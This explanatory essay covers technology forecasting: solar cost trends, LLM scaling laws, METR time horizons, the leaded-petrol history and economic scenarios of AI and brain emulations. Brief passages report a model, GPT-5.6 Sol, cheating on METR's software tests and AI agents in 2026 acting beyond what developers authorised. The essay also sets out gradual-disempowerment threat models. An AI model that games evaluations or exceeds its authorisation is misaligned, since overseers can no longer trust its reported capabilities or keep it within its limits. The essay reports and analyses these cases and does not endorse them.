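Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means choosing a past date and forecasting what came next. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, probably because shocks are correlated. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so good and bad years cancel out less than they would if they were independent.

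With a correlation parameter of 0.63 added, the model matched the size and distribution of the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit those errors, so the match is limited evidence for the model. When they estimated the parameter directly from the cost records, they got about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

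They then forecast the future price of solar panels. Solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents a watt in 2013. They predicted that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. With their parameters, the median for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range of about 2 cents to $1.20. They also compared solar with a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper, and gave solar an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024.

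Even with a range as wide as 2 cents to $1.20, a government choosing where to spend money on energy research would learn a lot from the probable direction and rough size of the change. Expert opinion isn't obviously better, since for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

The hindcasts make the method look better than it is because of how the technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, among them crude oil, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including later data that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. They had also picked technologies mainly because cost data existed, and people are less likely to keep twenty years of price records for a product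 that failed. Even among the remaining technologies, at horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. The method also can't forecast the cost of a technology that has no record yet. Nobody in 1940 could have extrapolated the price of a transistor, so Popper's argument still holds for wholly new kinds of technology.

Fast-improving technologies were also harder to forecast. On average, K, the size of the random shocks to costs, rose by about 0.76 for each unit of drift, the rate at which costs fall. A technology whose costs fall five times as fast therefore has shocks four or five times as large. In this sample, fast change makes a forecast for a given date less precise, but costs still follow a trend.

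People can forecast a technology's cost quite well without knowing how to change it. The main alternative to a time trend is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the added production causes the fall, governments can make solar power cheaper sooner by buying more panels, but if only time matters, buying more makes no difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from both methods and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In most cases, both were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how much buying more panels would lower the price.

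### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

The prediction error of large language models behaves much like the price of solar panels. Developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. By 2020 researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power.

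*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) explained that developers could use scaling laws to predict a model's loss before training it, but not which particular abilities it would have. In an early example, the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could add three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while versions less than a tenth of its size nearly always failed.

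In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets 3% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and co-authors found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Smoother scoring also helps only with abilities that somebody has thought to test.

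The problem was still there in late 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave its models' losses on a fixed set of the company's own code. According to the post, GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of reasoning written out in steps. Below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 45%. Nobody could have predicted the gains in mathematics from those percentages, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they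 will be and may not be testing for them.

The loss was less predictable by date than the scaling laws might suggest. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. A scaling law forecasts the loss a developer will get from a given amount of computing power with a given method. Forecasting the loss for a given year also requires predicting what developers will spend and invent. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI systems doing research.

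The sudden bend is uncertain because it comes from 13 models and one company's code, and because the early trend was uneven. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone equals more than three years of progress at the average early rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Other evidence also suggests an acceleration, though a smaller one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, another leading developer, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, progress is changing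 its own drift, which Farmer and Lafond's model assumes is constant.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would give people some control over abilities they can't predict, because stopping at a loss of 0.70 requires only measuring the loss and deciding to stop. Developers would first have to agree on a common test set, and they would need some reason to think that 0.70 is a safe place to stop.

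### Outgrowing the test

METR publishes the best-known forecast series for what AI systems can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating the chance of success to the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

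Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table extends each trend from the horizon of about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | After two years |
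|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

Two years ahead, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about nine months. This spread reflects the τ²/m term again, because a small error in the trend grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks. Readers of the same data also disagreed about what would come next. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

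The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and moved its tests to different software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and one of its estimates for GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. With the revised estimates, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In 2026 the models outgrew the tasks. If the longest tasks that METR can use reliably take L hours, the best model has a horizon of h hours, and the doubling time is T, the test will last for another

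t = T log₂(L/h)

Doubling the length of the longest tasks in a test extends its useful life by only one doubling time, just as halving the initial error extends a forecast of a chaotic system by only a fixed amount. METR later put the limit of its test at 16 hours, three times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, models would reach the limit in about 141 days, or by mid-April 2026, and if it doubled every 196 days, they would reach it at the end of September. The faster trend predicted the test's failure fairly well, since METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

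The test became unreliable because fitting its curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Many of the human times are also unreliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

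OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests, which made its time horizon very hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still had a reasonable idea of how capable the model was, partly from other benchmarks and partly from the long-term trend, so it was using the trend to check the tests that were supposed to measure it.

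Adding new tasks can keep a test like this useful for a while. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November and found that exponential growth continued where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. In the title of METR's own report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

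Critics think the horizons were misleading even while the test worked. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly exceed what models can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 AI agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, well below even METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

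Some of the gap comes from what METR measures. Its times are for people new to a project, who take longer than the staff who know it, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Success at OpenAI also varied a lot with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, so a single figure for task length leaves out much of what a manager would want to know. Naam's objection is therefore a good one against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work, but it is weaker against the trend, because OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

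Longer tasks won't fully solve the problem for work that needs judgement, because scoring that work is also slow. If it takes two years to learn whether a research direction was good, the developer will have long since replaced the model being tested.

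## Leaded petrol: a danger foreseen in 1925 and on sale until 2021

People can foresee a harm decades ahead and still fail to prevent it. This happened with tetraethyl lead, which oil companies added to petrol for most of the twentieth century. In the 1920s several scientists warned that it would slowly poison the public, but drivers in Algeria could still buy leaded petrol in July 2021.

### The additive and the first deaths

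An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark. But at higher compression, the ordinary petrol of the time burned too abruptly and made a noise called knock. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), looked for an additive to prevent this. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), his laboratory found that 3% iodine or 2% aniline would stop the knock, but nobody could supply enough of either. Tetraethyl lead worked at about one part in 1,300.

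Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, dates this discovery to 9 December 1921 and says that a penny's worth treated a gallon. He argues that GM had alternatives, including alcohol, and chose lead because it promised more money. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, estimated the profit at $36 million a year. Kettering acknowledged that alcohols prevented knock, so the companies' later claim that nothing else would work was false. This doesn't show that an alternative would have been as cheap.

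Warnings about leaded petrol began before it went on sale on 1 February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk, Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

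GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. GM and its partners had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and by 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the Bureau published about it.

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill among 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven dead there and at least 12 more at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several states soon banned leaded petrol.

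### What the scientists foresaw

Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. He told the participants that no federal law let him restrict the additive, even if they found it harmful. He didn't expect to need one, because the companies had assured him they would stop selling it in that case.

Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. That is about 3 grams for each of the 15 billion gallons that Kettering expected drivers to burn in 1926. Aub wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but before sales resumed he wanted proof that it wouldn't.

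Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated how much lead people would breathe in traffic. He had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, at about one part in 10,000. He worked out from the make-up of exhaust gas that leaded petrol would add a little over a milligram of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who spent ten hours in traffic would breathe about 4,500 litres of air, containing 0.45 litres of carbon monoxide and about half a milligram of lead. Another scientist had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause recognisable poisoning. Henderson's figure was a high estimate, since he assumed that no lead would stick in the exhaust pipe.

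Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that lead accumulates slowly and seldom causes striking symptoms. She said that a factory owner could control conditions inside the factory, but nobody could control them across a whole country.

Henderson also predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government woke up to the danger. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, dates this remark to a speech in April 1925 and notes that use was nearly universal by 1950.

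These forecasts were right about the kind of harm but vague about its size. The critics worried most about garage workers, drivers and traffic police. They didn't predict that the main victims would include children, or that lead would contribute to deaths from heart disease. But they didn't need that much detail to justify keeping the fuel off the market while somebody studied it.

### Why the sales resumed

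Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further. The companies said they would act on facts, not fears, and Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who worked for them, promised they would stop selling the fuel as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. This position put the burden of proof on the critics, who had little access to the product and no money to study it.

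Kehoe's research showed how hard the facts were to get. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs and compared them with untreated ones, but both groups contained about the same amount of lead because dust from old cans of the additive had got into the room. Kehoe concluded that the accident had spoiled the experiment, while Henderson thought it illustrated what happens when people keep such a substance around.

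Other participants had better reasons for doubt. Health officers in Ohio had looked for poisoned filling-station workers and found none. Rosner and Markowitz discovered that Emery Hayhurst, who presented the officers' reports, was secretly a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, but that doesn't mean the reports were false.

A draft resolution asked for sales to stop until a committee had investigated. The Ethyl Corporation had already suspended sales on 5 May. Howard was inclined to agree that they should stay suspended, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that decision. The final resolution only praised the company for its temporary suspension, which left the company free to resume sales.

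The Surgeon General's committee (1926) examined 252 men in about seven months. Among drivers, 2% of those using leaded petrol had high levels of lead in their stools, compared with 6% of those using ordinary petrol. Among garage and filling-station workers, the figures were 15% for leaded petrol and 6% for ordinary petrol. In two factories with a known lead problem, more than 80% of the workers had high levels. Nobody who had worked only with leaded petrol had clear symptoms of poisoning, and the committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban if regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

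This was a reasonable reading of the results for healthy adult men over about two years. But companies had sold only 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in 27 months, about 1% of the petrol Americans were burning, so the study couldn't show what would happen when almost every car used it. The committee acknowledged this, warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress never did, and the Ethyl Corporation funded the later studies, which Kehoe carried out.

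So Henderson and Hamilton foresaw the harm but had no power to prevent it. The companies could have stopped selling the fuel, but they expected large profits from it. Congress could have given the Surgeon General the same authority over fuels that the government already had over food, as Henderson proposed at the conference. Cities and states could ban the fuel, and New York City did for more than three years. Other governments could also ban it. According to Hansard (1928), a member of the British parliament asked a health minister whether he knew that Switzerland had prohibited the additive in 1925. The minister said he did not, saw no definite evidence of harm, and proposed no action while officials considered further research.

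### Fifty years of dependence

Kettering had told the conference that changes in engine design would work only once drivers could buy the new fuel everywhere. Once they could, manufacturers built engines that needed it, and leaded petrol became entrenched. A ban in 1925 would have affected one new product, but by 1950 it would have affected millions of cars and the refineries and filling stations that supplied them. According to Kovarik, 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

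People also forgot the debate of the 1920s. When companies sued over federal limits on lead in 1974, no lawyer on either side knew about that debate.

Researchers eventually got the evidence with better instruments. Mielke says that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to understand its effects. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in children's milk teeth. Children with the most lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least, after the researchers allowed for differences such as parents' IQ.

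Removing lead from petrol provided another test. James Pirkle and co-authors reported in 1994 that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre between the late 1970s and about 1990. Food companies had also stopped sealing cans with lead solder, so petrol doesn't explain the whole fall. In 2022 Michael McFarland and co-authors estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. That total depends on estimates of childhood blood lead levels going back to the 1940s.

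The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the limit, stress the importance of independent research. But car makers also had a new reason to want unleaded petrol, because from 1975 they were fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters. In the 1980s Minnesota's legislature tried to ban leaded petrol, but federal law did not allow it to. It petitioned Congress instead, and a rapid national reduction followed in 1986.

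Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. Smithsonian Magazine notes that 117 countries still used it less than 20 years before sales ended. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) led a 19-year campaign against it, which succeeded when Algerian filling stations stopped selling it in 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that the end of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) says the figure for deaths is also yearly.

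### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that fits much of this history. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. That means looking for errors, keeping alternatives available, and avoiding commitments that take decades to undo. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

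A made-up example shows why this requires less foresight. Suppose a government can approve an additive everywhere, for a benefit of 100, or approve it in a few regions and require engines that also run on ordinary petrol, for a benefit of 80. If the additive proves harmful, the harm and the cost of withdrawing it come to 1,000 after general approval and 50 after limited approval. If p is the chance that it is harmful, the expected values are 100 − 1,000p and 80 − 50p, so the government should choose limited approval if it thinks p is above about 2%. It can make this choice without predicting whether the additive is harmful, using only a rough estimate of p now and later measurements that reveal any harm in time.

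In 1926 this could have meant restricting sales to some states, testing people's blood every year at public expense, and keeping alcohol blends on the market. These measures might not have worked, because the instruments of the time could have missed the damage to children. Withdrawing the fuel also could not have undone all the harm. Mielke found that lead from petrol was still in city soil, and in the blood of children who lived nearby, long after the fuel was withdrawn.

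Leaded petrol also fits the dilemma less well than it first appears to, because in 1925 people had enough evidence to justify caution and control was still easy. But no authority could act before someone had proved harm. Looking for errors doesn't help much if the people who find them can't correct them, or if the company that profits from the product pays for the search.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They want more attention to the politics of innovation, including who takes part in decisions and which institutions make them. The events of 1925 support their argument. Even when reversing a decision would cost society little, it can cost the company that has to do it a great deal, and that company may have more influence.

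### What speed changes

Suppose a harm doubles every D months, and people need L months to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. By then it has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If people take two years to respond to a harm that grows by 10% a year, it will be about 1.2 times as large by the time they do. A harm that doubles every four months, which is roughly how fast METR's time horizons for AI models have grown since 2023, would double six times in those two years and become 64 times as large.

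| Doubling time | Growth during a 6-month response | Growth during a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

If people know the doubling time exactly, they can predict the fast curve as well as the slow one, but they have less control over it. To keep the fast harm from growing to more than 1.2 times its size, they would have to respond within about five weeks. In practice they have to estimate the doubling time, and small errors compound, as they did in the forecasts of METR's horizons. If the doubling time is really 4.4 months instead of 4, the harm grows about 44-fold in two years instead of 64-fold, but either figure shows that two years is far too long to wait.

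The formula treats the response time as fixed, but it can depend on how fast the harm appears. Cities banned leaded petrol within weeks of the deaths at Bayway. The slow poisoning of the public did much more damage, but a comparable response took half a century, partly because no single day looked worse than the one before. So slower growth doesn't always give people more control, though it helps if they are measuring the harm and someone has the authority to act. A gradual loss of human influence to AI might be as easy to ignore as the slow poisoning was.

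### The dispute about pace in 2026

In 2026 AI developers found that some of their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted beyond what the developers had authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should go further. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Evaluators could shorten L by noticing problems sooner, and coordination could lengthen D. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

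Others rejected a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that the industry didn't need one and had pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The Associated Press reported the same month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can correct a problem it has noticed without waiting for its competitors. This works best when the company can see the harm and expects to suffer for it, as Standard Oil did after Bayway, and less well when the harm falls on other people and is hard to trace, as with exhaust fumes. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides for itself when the problem is solved, as the Ethyl Corporation insisted on doing in 1925.

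A slowdown also delays whatever benefits the technology brings, and it gains only time. The 1925 suspension lasted long enough for one study of 252 men, and the public research that the committee had asked for did not continue after sales resumed. If developers pause training but nobody uses the pause to improve monitoring or to decide who may order a halt, L will be just as long when training restarts.

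The hardest objection to answer is Vinge's from 1993, that whoever stops will only let somebody else get there first. It was weaker against a ban on leaded petrol, because Switzerland could keep lead out of the air in its own cities whatever other countries did. A country that slows its own AI development is still exposed to systems built elsewhere, if those systems can do harm across borders. This is a reason to slow down together, as Amodei proposes, but it also explains why each government and company may wait for the others to slow down first.

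## Economies and institutions that nobody steers

If every government and company waits for the others to slow down, nobody chooses the result, but outsiders may still be able to forecast it. Suppose fifty boats fish the same bay and no authority limits the catch. A biologist can predict that the fish will run out without knowing what any captain wants. The captains may all believe the prediction and keep fishing, because a boat that stays in harbour only leaves more fish for the rest. The forecast assumes that nobody is in charge, so it would be wrong if the captains agreed on a quota and enforced it.

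Some writers have tried to forecast the distant future in this way, by working out what competition would produce if nobody stopped it.

### The wage of a worker who can be copied

Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer. The resulting emulation, which he calls an em, would think and behave much like the original person. The engineers wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought, just as someone copying a recording doesn't need to read music. Hanson then asks what ordinary economics implies about a world with ems as workers.

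Suppose a kind of office work pays $50 an hour, and an em that can do it costs $1 an hour in computer use and electricity. Whoever pays for a new copy gains $49 for every hour it works, so people make more copies. Each copy starts with the original's skills, so nobody has to train it. The wage falls as more workers compete for the same work. The table assumes it halves each time the number of workers quadruples.

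| Hourly wage | Workers, compared with the start | Hourly gain from one more copy | Total pay, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | $49 | 1 |
| $25 | 4 | $24 | 2 |
| $10 | 25 | $9 | 5 |
| $2 | 625 | $1 | 25 |
| $1 | 2,500 | $0 | 50 |

Copying stops being worthwhile when the wage falls to $1 an hour, the cost of running a copy. A different assumption about demand would change the number of workers, but the wage would still end up close to the running cost. If so many copies made computers scarce and raised the cost of running each copy to $3 an hour, the wage would settle near $3.

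Wages can fall this way even if nobody wants them to. If 99 of 100 owners refuse to make copies that earn less than $10 an hour, the remaining owner can still gain up to $9 an hour on each new copy, and will probably keep copying until the wage has fallen anyway. In the example, the workers together earn fifty times as much as before, but each one earns 98% less.

Hanson, quoted on the economics site Econlib, points out that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. When wages rose, more children survived, and the larger population competed for the same land until wages fell again. Ems would speed up this process because making a new adult worker would take minutes instead of about twenty years.

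This also leads Hanson to expect that most ems would be copies of at most a thousand or so very productive people, and would work for most of their waking hours. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human. Ems would live in a few dense cities, and their economy would double about every month. Humans would be unable to compete for jobs and would live on their investments. The era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

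He also estimated that his analysis would be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition. These figures are modest for a book that describes even the friendships and love affairs of ems, and they leave a large chance that the book is mostly wrong.

### Why competition might help a forecaster

Hanson expects a poorer and more competitive world to be easier to forecast in some respects than a rich one. He reasons that people with money to spare can live in many ways, so their choices are hard to predict. A business with a thin profit margin has fewer options, because it will fail if it does anything that costs much more than it earns.

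Robin Hanson doesn't think that greater intelligence undermines this kind of forecast. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he points out that most economic theory is based on the imaginary players of game theory, who always make the best possible move. Economists can therefore apply it to minds better than human ones. They can expect the firms that survive to have cut their costs without knowing how, much as a spectator can be confident that a strong chess engine will win without knowing which moves it will make.

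Chess has rules that determine who has won, but game theory often allows several equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody would gain by changing their behaviour alone. Drivers keep to the left in some countries and to the right in others, and both arrangements are stable. An economist who knows only that drivers want to avoid collisions can predict that they will all keep to the same side, but not which side.

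The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, raised a similar problem in Econlib (2016). He wrote that the analysis depends on which people become ems, and that there is no standard theory for predicting this. He expected owners to copy the most obedient people and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. In another Econlib post, however, Caplan agrees with Hanson that machines able to do nearly all human work at low cost would push wages down to subsistence, for humans as well as machines. He adds that the few remaining humans might live well on other income.

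Hanson argues, about AI in general, that if a free worker earns barely more than it costs to run, an owner gains very little by enslaving it. The owner may even lose more than that if free workers are better motivated. This reduces the incentive for slavery, but employers might still prefer to copy obedient workers when they cost no more than others.

#### What if governments step in?

A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson treats a lightly regulated world as a baseline so that people can see what regulation would change. Whether regulation could work depends largely on how many places adopt it. Suppose a region with 1% of the world economy allows free copying and doubles its output every month, while the rest of the world bans copying and doubles its output every year. The region would overtake the rest of the world in a little over seven months. Other countries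 would have that long to persuade it, cut off its supplies or use force.

Hanson thinks such intervention is possible. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he writes that people become deeply uncomfortable when they hear the distant future described in plausible detail, and that they might well support regulation to prevent that future if they believed the description. He thinks this happened with nuclear energy, and that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He says this usually doesn't happen because people believe such forecasts are only science fiction.

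A forecast of what happens when nobody steers can defeat itself if enough people believe it and organise to prevent the outcome. The forecaster then has to predict politics as well as wages. Hanson regards such intervention as a danger because he thinks long-term change has mostly been good. Someone who dislikes the world of ems could see the prospect of intervention as a reason to publicise the forecast.

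#### What if another kind of AI comes first?

In 2016 Hanson expected ordinary AI to take a long time to reach human ability. He had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards that goal in twenty years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Ordinary AI has since improved far more quickly, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2023 he still thought that brain emulations, or ems, might remain cheaper than other AI for many important tasks long after somebody could make them.

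If he is wrong about the order, his argument about wages still holds, because any worker that people can copy cheaply would have the same effect. In *AI is Acceleration*, he applies it to AI, saying that human wages should fall to AI subsistence levels once AI can replace almost all human labour. But he predicted the character, habits and friendships of ems from the fact that they were once human, so those predictions would be of little use for understanding a world run by other kinds of machines.

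### Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios

Hanson's ems are still recognisably people. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether competition would preserve even that resemblance. He argued against the belief that evolution tends towards higher and more valuable forms of life, and described two ways evolution could go wrong.

In one scenario, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can replace parts of them. A firm sells a module that does arithmetic better than a human mind, so people buy it. Later they buy modules for planning, language and judgement. Each purchase makes the buyer more productive, and people who refuse lose business to those who buy. But the most efficient combination of modules may not be conscious, so the result could be a rich and very intelligent society in which nobody experiences anything.

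In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes their lives worth living. According to one theory, people play, joke, dance and make art partly because these activities evolved to show off health and intelligence. If minds can inspect each other directly, they no longer need such displays. Minds that still spend time and money on them will then lose ground to minds that only work.

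This could happen quickly. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and any money they invest doubles each year. One group reinvests everything. The other spends 10% of its wealth each year on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. After 20 years, the second group is over 100,000 times richer than when it started, but it owns only about 11% of the total. After 50 years, it owns about 0.5%. This small share hurts the group only if wealth stops growing so easily and the groups have to compete for something fixed, such as land or energy.

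Every step in these scenarios is easy to understand, and none requires an incomprehensible mind. A buyer who chooses a better arithmetic module knows exactly why, but the buyers have no way to stop together. Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which traits competition rewards, and that this might require a single world authority.

He presented the scenarios as possibilities to guard against, not predictions. They depend on unknown facts, such as whether consciousness is an optional feature that uses extra resources or comes with any mind that can do the work. If it comes with any such mind, competition can't remove it.

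### Gradual disempowerment

Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios both require somebody to upload a mind first. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through steady improvements in ordinary AI, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. They define disempowerment as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

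They begin by explaining why large institutions now serve people at all, however imperfectly. Some human influence over institutions is deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but they think more of it exists because institutions can't function without people. A government that starves its population loses its taxpayers and soldiers. They say this kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen what happens without it.

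#### How each institution could stop needing people

Most people can buy what they need because they can sell their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of that income goes to people, and their preferences have less effect on what firms produce. Firms that insist on human supervision may lose to those that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers need AI sooner.

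Wages could rise or fall as this happens. If total output grew a hundredfold while the share going to workers fell from 60% to 1%, workers' total pay would rise by two-thirds. If output grew only twentyfold, their pay would fall by two-thirds. In either case, workers would do almost none of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can't meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if AI systems or their owners outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

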